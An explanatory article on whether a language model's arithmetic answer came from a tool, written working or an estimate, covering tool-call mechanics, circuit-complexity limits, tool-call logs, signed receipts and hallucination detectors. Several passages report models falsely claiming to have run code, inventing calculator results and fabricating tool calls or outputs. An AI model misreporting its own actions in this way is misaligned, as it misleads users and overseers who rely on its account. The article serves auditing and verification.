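# How to tell whether a language model's arithmetic answer came from a tool, a written procedure or an estimate

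## The ways a language model can arrive at a number

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. People often ask chatbots built on these models to do arithmetic, such as adding up an invoice, calculating a dosage or finding the growth rate in a column of sales figures. The model may produce the number by running code, working through the calculation in writing or estimating it, and the number looks the same in each case.

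The example throughout is the multiplication 74,829 × 6,153 = 460,422,837, which is trivial with a calculator but tedious by hand.

### Tokens, forward passes and written working

Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. One run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, produces one token. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the network as estimating a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens before it. Software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

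Even an answer with no written working takes several forward passes, one for each token. If a model splits numbers into groups of three digits and treats commas as separate tokens, 460,422,837 is five tokens. The model has to produce 460 first, which is awkward because a person multiplying on paper starts with the units and reaches the leading digits last.

Many models write out some working before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. This helps because every written token becomes input for later forward passes, so the model can use partial results it has already written. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, describes the alternative as answering in a single pass, with "no scratch work, no checking". Here, "single pass" means writing the reply straight through, which can still take many forward passes. The guide's example of written working is finding the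 greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model writes 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, and reads off the answer, 21.

### What happens in a tool call

Writing tokens is all that a language model does. It cannot execute a program, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* is blunt about this: "The model never runs anything on its own." What it can write is a tool call, a structured request that outside software executes and answers. That software is the runtime. OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps, which for the multiplication look like this:

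1. The developer's program sends the model the user's question and a list of available tools. The list gives each tool's name, what it does and what input it takes.
2. The model writes a tool call in place of an answer. It names the Python tool and supplies the input `print(74829 * 6153)`.
3. The runtime executes the code. An ordinary processor does the multiplication and returns 460422837.
4. The runtime adds this result to the context, the text that the model takes as input, with an identifier that ties it to the call.
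5. The model continues writing from the enlarged context. It produces a sentence with 460,422,837 in it, or else another tool call.

Hallinan and colleagues describe a tool as a name, its documentation, its parameters and an executable function. Only the first three enter the model's context. The runtime applies the function to the model's input and adds the result to the text from which the model generates the rest of its reply. The model therefore still generates the digits in the final sentence one token at a time, even when the calculation was correct. Current models can easily copy nine digits, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee an accurate copy.

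A tool's code can run in the developer's own application or on the provider's servers. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, for example, runs Python on OpenAI's servers in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine.

### Five routes to the answer

A tool call is the first route. The second is an explicit procedure, a sequence of steps that gives the exact answer if each step is right. Column multiplication is the familiar one:

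```
        74,829
     ×   6,153
  ------------
       224,487    (74,829 × 3)
     3,741,450    (74,829 × 50)
     7,482,900    (74,829 × 100)
   448,974,000    (74,829 × 6,000)
  ------------
   460,422,837
```

The model may write these lines in its reply, or in a chain of thought that the user never sees.

A model can also write 460,422,837 directly after the question. Any calculation then happened inside the forward passes, with no written intermediate steps. This is unwritten computation, and models are getting better at it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for that model, reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps.

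A model can also recall an answer that appeared many times in its training text, such as 12 × 12 = 144, just as it can recall the name of a capital city. It is unlikely to have recalled the whole of 460,422,837, because there are 810 million ways to pair a five-digit number with a four-digit one, and few of those products appear in print. It may still recall small pieces of the calculation, such as 9 × 3 = 27.

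The last route is an estimate, an answer of about the right size whose digits the model did not all work out. Rounding gives 75,000 × 6,000 = 450,000,000, which is about 2.3% too low and recognizable as an estimate by its row of zeros. Other estimates look exact. For example, 460,418,237 has the right number of digits, the right first three digits and the right last digit (9 × 3 = 27, so the product must end in 7), but it is wrong, and a reader without a calculator has no way to see that.

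Models often combine these routes in one answer. A model might write "roughly 450 million" in its chain of thought, call Python, and compare the two figures, using the tool's digits for the answer and the estimate as a check. Column multiplication also combines routes. A model that writes 74,829 × 3 = 224,487 on one line has usually not written out the carries, so it produced that line through unwritten computation, recall of the times tables, or both.

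Google's *Use external tools with chat*, an undated tutorial for a now-retired chat interface, contains an example from an early model. The problem concerns 77 houses with 31 cats each. Every cat owns 14 mittens and 6 hats, each mitten takes 141 metres of yarn and each hat 55, and the correct total is 5,499,648 metres. The model wrote out the right six operations but miscalculated four of them. For 2,387 × 14, for instance, it wrote 33,318 instead of 33,418. Its total of 5,508,278 was still within 0.2% of the correct one. The model showed an explicit procedure, but someone who saw only the total could easily mistake it for a careful estimate.

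In the tutorial's next attempt, the model was prompted to put each calculation between a pair of calculator tags and then stop, so that a real calculator could supply the result. It wrote the tags but did not stop. After tagging 77 × 31, it gave the result itself as 2,377 (the correct value is 2,387), and its final answer was 5,335,322, about 3% too low. Anyone reading that reply would see a calculator request followed by a number, although no calculator had run. Google's code fixed this by cutting the model's text off at the closing tag, evaluating the expression and inserting the true value. The model then reached the correct answer, 5,499,648, in all five test runs.

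Current interfaces make a model stop writing when it calls a tool. For example, when Claude, Anthropic's model, calls a tool that runs in the developer's application, the response ends with a marker that a call is pending, and Claude writes nothing more until the application sends back a result.

### Available, used and reported

People who ask whether a model "used a calculator" may want to know which methods were available to the model, which one produced this answer, or which one the model's explanation describes.

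The answers can all differ. Suppose a developer switches on the Python tool and a user asks for 74,829 × 6,153. The model writes 460,422,837 with no tool call and adds that it ran the numbers in Python. The tool was available, unwritten computation produced the answer, and the self-report is false. The number happens to be correct, which settles nothing about the method. (Models do sometimes claim to have run code that they never ran.)

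Whether a tool is available is easy to establish because the developer controls it. In OpenAI's interface, setting `tool_choice` to "required" forces a call, while "none" has the same effect as offering no tools. By default, the model can either call a tool or answer directly, so it may not use a calculator even when it has one. Skipping the call saves a round trip, and Anthropic advises developers to do without tools where the model can answer from its training alone.

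Benchmark tables also label whether tools were available. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, reports 74.2% "with tools" on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, and 73.4% with "no tools" on a test of chart reading. "No tools" rules out a tool call but leaves the other four routes open. The page gives scores at each model's highest effort setting unless it notes otherwise, so the model may have written out a lot of working to get a "no tools" result.

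The label "with tools" is even vaguer, because it does not mean that the model called a tool on every question or that the tool was a calculator. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that restates Anthropic's test conditions for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the tools included web search, web page retrieval and code execution. Some of the gain could therefore come from looking things up. Test conditions may also differ from those in a product. OpenAI notes that its evaluations may differ from ChatGPT in the tools available, among other things.

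Evaluators separate scores with tools from scores without them because they measure different abilities. A score without tools reflects what the model can do with its own forward passes and writing. A score with tools also reflects whether the model can choose a tool, write a correct request and interpret the result. The gap between the two scores varies from model to model. In figures that R&amp;D World (2026) collected from the companies' own publications, tools raised Claude Mythos 5's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 59.0% to 64.5% and GPT-5.5's from 41.4% to 52.2%, nearly twice the gain. Tools can also change which model scores higher. Mythos 5 scored 2.2 points above Mythos Preview without tools and 0.2 points below it with them.

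Access to tools can change what a mathematics test measures. OpenAI (2025) reported that o4-mini, with access to Python, scored 99.5% on the AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a short program can sometimes find one by trying every possibility. OpenAI acknowledged that a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier and wrote that the results "should not be compared" with those of models without tools.

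The route has practical consequences for the person who asked. Suppose the multiplication gives the price of an order for 74,829 parts at $61.53 each. The exact total is $4,604,228.37, and the rounded estimate is $4.5 million. The estimate is good enough for deciding whether the order fits a $5 million budget, but an invoice based on it would be more than $104,000 short. The route also determines what the user can check. If the model called Python, the user can confirm that the code contains the right two numbers and the right operation. If it wrote out column multiplication, the user can check each line. If it showed no working, the user has to redo the calculation.

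### Who can see what

How far anyone can get with the second question, the one about the route actually taken, depends on their access to the system.

| | Tool calls | Chain of thought | Network's internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Requests and results; also the execution, for tools on its own servers | Raw text | Yes |
| Developer using the provider's interface for programs | Requests and results; also the execution, for the developer's own tools | A summary or nothing | No |
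| Chat user | What the app displays | What the app displays | No |
| Person running open weights | Everything | Raw text | Yes |

Developers can get good evidence of whether a model used a tool. If the tool is their own, their program runs it and can log every request. If the provider runs the tool, the response includes a record of what ran. *Class ResponseCodeInterpreterToolCall*, a reference page for Java programmers using OpenAI's Python tool, lists the fields that come with each call, which include the code, the outputs and a status that can be "completed", "failed" or "incomplete". A call with the status "failed" is no evidence that the tool produced the answer. According to the page, the code can also be missing from the record.

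Developers see much less of the chain of thought. Anthropic never returns the raw text. It returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty block, which is the default on recent models including Fable 5.2. An empty block still shows that the model did some written working, because a model that skips this step on a simple request returns no block at all. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and offers a summary; *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. OpenAI does report how many tokens went into the hidden working, and in an example from *Reasoning models* the figure is 1,024 out of 1,186 output tokens. If 460,422,837 arrived with a count like that and no tool call, a developer could conclude that the model had written a good deal first, but not whether it had written column multiplication or three rounds of guesswork.

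According to the same guide, OpenAI's system keeps the questions and answers in a conversation of several turns but discards the hidden working. When a user later asks "how did you get that?", the steps may no longer be in the model's context.

Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* explains that ChatGPT and the API use the same Python tool. But a chat user sees only as much of the tool call as the app's designers chose to show, and has to trust that display unless the runtime provides something like a signed receipt.

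Open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and run, remove most of these limits. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, outputs its raw chain of thought in a separate channel from the final answer. Whoever runs the model also runs the runtime, and so has the full log. They can also record the network's internal activity during each forward pass and train a probe, a small classifier that reads information such as a carry digit from that activity. Outside researchers cannot do this with Claude or GPT-6, because their weights are not public. The most direct evidence about unwritten arithmetic therefore comes either from open models, the best of which are some months behind the leading closed ones, or from the companies that develop the closed models.

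## What theory says an answer can reveal about the method

Suppose three systems can answer 74,829 × 6,153. One looks up the product in a huge table, one does column multiplication, and one sends the problem to a calculator. If all three work properly, they return 460,422,837 and agree on every other multiplication too, so no number of correct answers is enough to tell them apart. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means the evidence fits several explanations equally well.

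An answer changes the odds between two methods only if one method was more likely than the other to produce it. Suppose a model is right half the time when it multiplies without writing anything down, and practically always when it calls a calculator. One correct answer then doubles the odds in favor of the calculator, and ten in a row multiply them by 1,024. But careful column multiplication is also practically always right, so those ten answers don't help distinguish it from the calculator.

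An error can help distinguish a written procedure from a tool. Someone who forgets the 1 carried into the ten-thousands column gets 460,412,837, which is exactly 10,000 too low. A calculator doesn't make that kind of mistake. Evidence from outside the answer, such as a log of tool calls, is more direct.

Limits on memory and time can also rule out methods. A table of all 810 million products of a five-digit and a four-digit number would fit on a phone. For pairs of 20-digit numbers, the table would need about 8 × 10³⁹ entries, far more than all the world's computers could store. A system that reliably multiplies 20-digit numbers is therefore not looking up whole products. The limit on time is harder to determine and depends on how language models are built.

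### How much one forward pass can do

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the input tokens at the same time and passes its results to the next. The designers fix the number of layers in advance, so a longer input gives the network more work to do in parallel but no more steps to do one after another.

Computer scientists study this kind of limit using circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many steps have to happen in sequence. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits with threshold gates can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input is. A threshold gate checks whether at least a set number of its inputs are on. The number of gates can grow with the input length, but only polynomially, for example as its square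 or cube.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that TC0 circuits can compute anything that a log-precision transformer computes in one forward pass. "Log-precision" means that the number of bits in each number inside the network is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, that logarithm is about 20.

The proof replaces each layer with a piece of circuit. A circuit of depth three can compute any operation on only a few of these short numbers without too many gates. Attention, which combines information from all the tokens, is harder because it involves adding up a long list of numbers, but threshold circuits can do that addition accurately enough at some fixed depth *s*. A transformer with *d* layers then becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2*s*)*d*, which doesn't depend on the length of the input. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision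 Transformers* (2022) tightened the result by showing that a simpler recipe can generate the circuits for every input length.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that log-precision transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if their input includes enough pause tokens, which are fillers that carry no information. Pause tokens let the network do more work in parallel without adding sequential steps, whereas written working adds them because each written token feeds into later passes.

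### Why exact multiplication needs no written steps

Column multiplication looks sequential, since people carry from one column to the next, but much of the work can happen at once. The number 6,153 is a sum of powers of two: 4,096 + 2,048 + 8 + 1. The product is therefore

306,499,584 + 153,249,792 + 598,632 + 74,829 = 460,422,837.

Multiplying a binary number by a power of two only shifts its digits, so a circuit can produce all four terms at the same time. It then has to add them. When you add two decimal numbers, a column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. A circuit can check this for all the columns at once instead of working out the carries one by one.

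Adding a long list of numbers takes more layers of gates, but the number of layers is still fixed. *Some algebraic and geometric computations in CH via Chow forms* (2026) restates this as a known result, along with the fact that integer division is in TC0. Hesse, Allender and Barrington settled division, the harder case, in 2002. Their *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”* (2014) retracted part of one corollary but not the main theorem.

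So the depth limit doesn't rule out a model computing an exact product without writing out any steps. If a model answers 460,422,837 with no tool call or chain of thought, the correct digits are no reason to suspect a hidden calculator.

### Modular exponentiation as a test problem

A better test would use a problem that nobody knows how to solve in a few parallel steps. Modular exponentiation is a good candidate. It means raising a number to a power, dividing the result by another number (the modulus) and keeping the remainder. For example, 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, so 3⁵ mod 7 = 5.

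A computer usually finds 74,829⁶¹⁵³ mod *m* by repeated squaring. It squares 74,829 and keeps the remainder after dividing by *m*, then squares that remainder, and so on. Twelve squarings take it to the power 4,096. Since 6,153 = 4,096 + 2,048 + 8 + 1, it then multiplies the results for those four powers, again keeping only the remainder. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, whereas all four terms in the ordinary multiplication were available at once. A 20-digit exponent takes about 65 squarings, and longer exponents take more.

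The test needs a long exponent because a short one allows the shortcut of computing the whole power and dividing once. This is feasible for 74,829⁶¹⁵³, which has about 30,000 digits, but not with a 20-digit exponent, which would give the power more than 10¹⁹ digits.

Fich and Tompa, in *The parallel complexity of exponentiating polynomials over finite fields* (1988), described modular exponentiation as a fundamental problem with no known efficient parallel algorithm. Bernstein and Sorenson, in *Modular exponentiation via the explicit Chinese remainder theorem* (2007), found a parallel method that takes time proportional to *n*/log log *n* for an input of *n* bits. The saving is small because log log *n* is only about 4 for a million-bit input. The number of steps still grows with the input, whereas TC0 requires it to stay fixed.

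As of December 2026, there appears to be no published shallow method for modular exponentiation, but there is also no proof that one is impossible. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) notes that a proof placing any problem outside TC0 would immediately give a limit on transformers. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a lower bound for modular exponentiation, but only for constant-depth circuits with a more restricted set of gates than TC0 allows. For general circuits, it says that no available technique can prove even that the number of gates must grow faster than the input.

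That was in May. In November, an OpenAI model may have found a bound of this kind for a different problem, checking a list for duplicates, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Independent specialists have not yet verified the proof. Even if it holds, the bound is on the number of gates rather than the depth, so it wouldn't settle whether a shallow method for modular exponentiation exists.

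Someone could also find a shallow method for modular exponentiation. Other assumptions about which problems are hard have come into question this year. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had each said one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the limits of computation that hundreds of studies rely on. The two researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organize an independent review of the proofs. *Deterministic NC Quadratic Root Counting in Characteristic Two* (2026) cites a paper titled "Bipartite matching is in NC", which answers a long-open question about whether a fast parallel algorithm exists for pairing up the members of two groups.

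For now, a long modular exponentiation is a better test than a product. If the exponent and the modulus both have 20 digits and a model gives the right remainder, it could not plausibly have guessed it. Rounding the numbers to estimate the answer wouldn't work either, because a small change to the exponent usually gives an unrelated remainder. To calculate the remainder without writing anything down, the network would need either a shortcut that nobody has published or enough layers for all the squarings. It is much more likely that the model used a tool or wrote out its working.

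The test can't distinguish a tool call from a long hidden chain of thought, since a model can write out repeated squaring. The theory describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't predict the length at which a given model must fail.

A small modulus makes the test much weaker because the remainders soon repeat. The powers of 3 modulo 7 go 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1 and then start again. Since 74,829 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 6, 3⁷⁴⁸²⁹ mod 7 is the third number in the cycle, 6. A shallow circuit can do this division and look up the answer in a table of six entries, and a model that guesses has a one-in-six chance of being right.

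### Why no set of tests can prove that a model follows a procedure

A perfect record on longer and longer problems doesn't prove that a model has learned a procedure that is exact at every length. Theorem 2 of *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) establishes this for models in which each step can read the earlier steps, as in a chain of thought. For any finite set of tests, some possible model passes them all and still goes wrong on a longer input.

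The proof constructs one for an almost trivial task. At each step, the model only has to copy its state, which is either *u* or *v*. It starts with *u*, so it should write *u* forever. One part of the network looks up the correct state and gives it a score of *R*. The other part, a single attention head, increases the score of *v* by a weighted average over the whole context, in which each step marker has the value 4*R* and every other token 0.

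The first token has a huge weight, so the average stays close to zero while the context is short. As the context grows, step markers come to make up about half of it, and the average rises toward 2*R*. Once the average passes *R*, the model writes *v* and copies it from then on.

The construction works because the weight of the first token can depend on the tests. If the longest test has 100 tokens, a weight of 305 is enough when every other token has a weight of 1. The model then copies *u* correctly for 151 steps and fails on the 152nd, when its context reaches 311 tokens. Testing every input up to some length doesn't help, since a similar model can fail just beyond that length. Mohsenvand describes the theorem as an instance of Edward Moore's 1956 result that no finite experiment can identify a machine with an unlimited number of internal states.

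This model is an artificial construction, and the theorem doesn't imply that trained models behave like it. Mohsenvand also proved that a model can read its earlier steps and still be exact, as long as those steps never shift the scores enough to overturn a correct choice. But showing that a model meets this condition requires knowing how the network works internally, which can't be learned by asking more test questions. Some failures in practice do appear only on very long problems. In the paper's comparison of models, GPT-6.1 Sol's only errors were on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits.

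Theorem 1 describes a setup in which a finite check is enough. Sketchpad gives a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, a sheet of digits but shows it only three cells at a time. In column addition, these are the carry and the two digits of one column. The model outputs the result for that view, and a runtime writes it on the sheet and moves to the next view. The model sees nothing of the earlier steps except what is in those three cells. Multiplying 74,829 by 6,153 this way takes 56 steps.

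The views are so small that they can all be listed. The carry is blank or 1, and each digit is blank or 0 to 9, so addition has 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 views. The other operations bring the total to 2,446. If the model handles every view correctly, each step turns one correct sheet into another, and the final answer is exact however long the numbers are. After training on these views, Qwen3.5-0.8B passed all 2,446 checks in 3.5 minutes on a laptop.

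The guarantee depends on ordinary runtime code to lay out each problem correctly. It also depends on the hardware and numerical precision used in the check. When Mohsenvand compressed a preliminary version of the model to 4-bit numbers, some correct outputs went from leading by 9.4 points to trailing by 8.9.

### What a model could do and what it has learned

The TC0 results show that some transformer could multiply exactly without writing out any steps, given enough pause tokens. They don't show that training produces such a transformer, so researchers look for arithmetic circuits inside trained models.

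Sketchpad gives an idea of how large the gap can be. Before the extra training, Qwen3.5-0.8B passed only 12 of the 2,446 views, all of which only required copying a digit. With eight solved examples in the prompt, it passed at most 158 of the remaining 2,380. The training that took it to a perfect score added only 1.2% to its parameters. The unusual format may have caused part of the original failure, since before the extra training the model got 15 of 20 two-digit products right when answering ordinary text questions without a chain of thought.

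## Records of tool calls and what they prove

The most direct way to find out whether a model used a calculator is to look at the runtime's log of tool calls. For the multiplication, an entry might look like this:

```
tool      python
input     print(74829 * 6153)
output    460422837
status    completed
```

If the log is genuine, this entry shows that Python ran and returned the right product.

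### From a logged call to the answer

A log has to record what ran as well as what the model requested, because models sometimes request tools that don't exist. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) tested ten models on prompts designed to provoke faulty calls. The models named a nonexistent tool 34 times in 600 prompts when they wrote their calls as ordinary text, and 3 times in 600 when the interface held them to a fixed format. A log of requests would contain all 37 calls, although none of them could have run.

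*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a logging program that distinguishes four outcomes: the tool finishes normally, the tool runs but returns an error, the tool crashes partway through, or the request fails a check before anything runs.

Even a completed call doesn't show that the answer came from the tool. The model may have worked out the product in its chain of thought and then called Python to check it, or it may have ignored Python's result and written its own number. If the tool's result and the model's answer are both 460,422,837, the log doesn't show whether the model used the tool's result or reached the same number another way.

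A mistake in the call can be stronger evidence of where the answer came from. Suppose the model swaps two digits and the log shows `print(74829 * 6135)`, which returns 459,075,915. If that number appears in the answer, the model almost certainly took it from the tool, because a model that multiplied the correct numbers itself would be very unlikely to get the same wrong product.

*Actions with Receipts* (2026) proposes a more precise record that ties each claim in an answer to an exact stretch of a tool's output. The record stores the quoted text, its position and a hash of the source, which is a short code that changes if even one character of the source changes. For the multiplication, the record would point to the nine digits that Python returned, and an auditor could replay the run to find them. This would show that the answer agrees with the tool's output, but the model could still have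 reached the same digits independently.

### When an empty log rules out a tool

An empty log rules out tool use only if every available tool writes to it. Suppose a developer logs every call to their application's calculator but has also switched on the provider's Python tool. The model can then run Python on the provider's servers without the developer's log recording it, so the developer also has to check the record of tool calls in the provider's response.

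Calls to tools with other purposes count too, because a command line or a web browser can also multiply two numbers. Maxwell's program sits between the model's software and its tools, and its log is complete only if the model can't bypass it, for example through direct access to a command line.

Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that an empty log looks the same whether an agent (a model that carries out tasks using tools) did nothing or acted without being recorded. The log's operator can also leave out entries when a user asks for them. If the operator returns ten of twenty entries, each of the ten can pass every check for tampering, and the user cannot tell from them that the others exist.

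An empty log is most convincing when an open-weight model runs on a computer disconnected from the network. Disconnecting the computer rules out a remote calculator but not a local one such as Python, so the person running the model also needs a runtime that cannot execute tool calls, which they can confirm by reading its code. The computer still does billions of multiplications to run the neural network, but no separate program calculates 74,829 × 6,153.

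Suppose someone runs a model without tools and can read its raw chain of thought. If the model writes 460,422,837 with nothing before it, they can rule out both a tool call and a written procedure. The answer must then have come from unwritten computation, recall or an extraordinarily lucky estimate. This conclusion applies only to that setup, since the same model may have a calculator in a chat app.

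For agents that need tools, Figuera describes a system by Jing Zhang that records every action in the core of the operating system. The system requires the owner to control the machine, and customers of a closed model do not have that control.

### How a signed receipt works

People who use closed models have to rely on logs that someone else keeps. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes a system called NabaOS, in which the runtime signs a receipt for every tool call. Applied to the multiplication, it works like this:

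1. The model calls Python, and the runtime executes the code.
2. The runtime computes one hash of the input and another of the output.
3. It combines the hashes with the tool's name, the time and an identifier, and signs the result with a secret key that the model never sees. The receipt also lists key facts from the output, in this case the product.
4. The runtime gives the model the output and the receipt's identifier.
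5. The model writes its answer and adds tags saying where each claim came from. A claim based on a tool has to cite a receipt.
6. A checker looks up each cited receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts.

If an answer falsely attributes a calculation to Python, there is no record of the call to cite, and an invented identifier won't match the runtime's records. If the model did call Python but then wrote 460,418,237, the checker can see that this differs from the recorded product.

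The tags in step 5 are self-reported, and models don't always supply them. Basu found that Claude supplied them about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%. The checker treats an answer without tags as having no evidence, but it can still catch some errors without them, such as a reference to a receipt that doesn't exist.

The signature may also cover less than Basu intended. Basu writes that it protects the number of results a tool returned, but the printed formula omits that number. Under the formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count without invalidating the signature, but could not do the same to the output, because the signature covers its hash.

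Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios with simulated tool calls, in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Basu inserted an error into a correct answer in 1,200 of the scenarios, 200 for each type of error, and left the other 600 clean.

| Inserted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
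| A fact that differs from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong count of the tool's results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A web source that the model never opened | 78.4% |

The checks added less than 15 milliseconds to each response and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, which is hard to reconcile with the table because the six types were equally common and their detection rates average about 87%.

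A false claim to have used Python belongs in the first row, and a miscopied product belongs in the third. Looking up receipts is mechanical and should catch every invented receipt, so the system probably missed 5.8% of the cases in the first row because it is hard to recognize, in ordinary prose, that the model is claiming to have used a tool.

Inserted errors may be easier to catch than the ones models make on their own. Maxwell built a checker that compares a model's claims about its actions with signed receipts, and it was right on 93.2% of a fixed benchmark of 250 cases. Maxwell then ran 60 live tests in which two open-weight models called real tools, some deliberately made to fail, and wrote their own answers. The checker caught 25 of the 26 answers with unsupported claims, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. Seven of those 13 were honest reports that the model had tried something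 and failed.

The checker still did better with the receipts, judging 46 of the 60 live answers correctly, compared with 35 when it had only the text.

### Who holds the key

Basu's receipts protect the user from the model's mistakes but not from the company that runs the software. Figuera points out that the runtime holds the secret key, so whoever controls the runtime can sign a receipt for a call that never happened.

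Basu's method also uses the same key to sign and check receipts, so an outsider who could check a receipt could also forge one. Maxwell's program instead signs receipts with a private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key without being able to forge them. The user still has to trust whoever holds the private key.

Figuera proposes that the service receiving a call should sign the receipt. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The company running the agent cannot forge these receipts because it doesn't have the service's signing key. But services have little reason to issue them, and Figuera wrote in May 2026 that none had adopted the system.

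Signed receipts also work less well for arithmetic than for something like a bank transfer, because a bank is independent of the company that runs the agent. A Python tool often runs on the AI provider's own servers, so the provider would be signing receipts for its own tool calls.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that two of four vendors, Anthropic and Google's Vertex platform, sign tool calls or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI enforces the format of calls without signing them, and Amazon's Bedrock platform keeps audit logs but doesn't sign each call. A provider can use the signatures to confirm that nobody has altered a record, but outsiders can't use them to verify for themselves where the record came from.

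### Finding answers that don't match the tool

Once there is a trustworthy record, someone still has to compare it with what the model wrote. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, built a dataset of 48,741 examples to measure how well software can do this. An answer can be correct, or it can go wrong in one of four ways:

- It contradicts the tool's output, for example by giving 460,418,237 when Python returned 460422837.
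- It adds information that the tool's output doesn't support.
- It leaves out something that the user asked for and the tool supplied.
- It refers to an action that none of the available tools could perform.

The last type is the closest to a false claim to have used a calculator, but many of the examples are offers to do something, such as make a booking, rather than claims to have done it.

The researchers made most of the faulty examples by editing either the answer or the tool's output, so they knew exactly where each error was. They also collected unedited answers from small open-weight models. Among 2,155 faulty unedited answers, 14.2% contradicted the tool's output. Answers that left something out or added something unsupported were much more common.

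Ivanov and colleagues scored detectors using F1, which combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Detector | Marking the wrong words | Classifying the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| General models given only instructions | 65.5–67.8 | 64.5–65.9 |
| Best model trained on ToolHACE | 78.95 | 95.40 |

The best trained model was Qwen3.5-2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. The three general models, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6, did worst at marking contradictions, scoring 51 to 56, compared with 71.8 for the trained model.

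The high score for whole answers may not carry over to other data, because the trained model learned from the same kind of edited examples used in the test, and edits can leave telltale patterns. In an early version of the dataset, 99% of the answers that referred to an impossible action ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like". The researchers rewrote those sentences, but a detector may have learned other patterns that nobody noticed.

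A short program can check a single product by removing the commas from the answer and comparing the digits with the tool's output. This stops working when the model transforms the result. If Python calculates a price in cents and returns 460422837, but the answer gives $4,604,228.37, the program has to convert cents to dollars before comparing them.

### How often tool use goes wrong

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that 9% of 814 tool calls by Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, involved hallucination. The model worked on 95 everyday tasks, such as summarizing the news or analyzing a spreadsheet, with 527 tools to choose from.

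The 9% figure is a share of tool invocations, not answers, and the loose definition behind it covers both hallucinated calls and fabricated tool outputs. It therefore doesn't mean that Claude falsely claimed to have used a tool in 9% of its answers. The researchers write that the problem arises most often when a model invents information partway through a multi-step task. Such a model may have called some tools correctly and made up what it needed for the next one.

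The total of 814 invocations appears to include searches for a suitable tool. Claude averaged 5.59 tool executions and 2.98 searches per task, which comes to about 814 over 95 tasks. If so, about 283 of the invocations were searches, and the paper doesn't give a separate hallucination rate for the roughly 531 tool executions.

Studies that count whole tasks produce much higher figures. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 runs by coding agents. The two results may be compatible. If each call had an independent 9% chance of going wrong, a task with eight calls would have about a 53% chance of containing at least one error. The studies also looked at different tasks and used different definitions, so neither figure measures how often a chatbot lies about using a calculator.

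The LiveMCPBench analysis also shows that a complete record of tool calls can be misread. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, was given the history of tool calls and judged whether Claude had completed each task. Hallucinations could have misled it in 11 cases, and it detected the problem in 8 of them.

### What token counts, bills and response times reveal

Outsiders often have no log. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* that a customer of a typical commercial service can see only the request, the final answer and the usage figures reported by the provider. Those figures can still provide clues about hidden work.

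The most useful record is the number of hidden reasoning tokens, which providers report because they charge for them. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), the company bills these tokens as output even though the customer cannot see them. In tests of four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, Sun and colleagues found that the hidden reasoning was 25 to 46 times as long as the answer.

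A count of zero, with no tool call, would suggest that the model went straight to its answer. A small count is harder to interpret. Column multiplication of 74,829 by 6,153 has four intermediate products, which take 18 tokens if each comma and each group of up to three digits is one token. A count of 12 would therefore be too low for the model to have written them all out. But it could have used a shortcut:

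75,000 × 6,153 = 461,475,000
171 × 6,153 = 1,052,163
461,475,000 − 1,052,163 = 460,422,837

The two intermediate results take only 10 tokens. A large count doesn't identify the method either.

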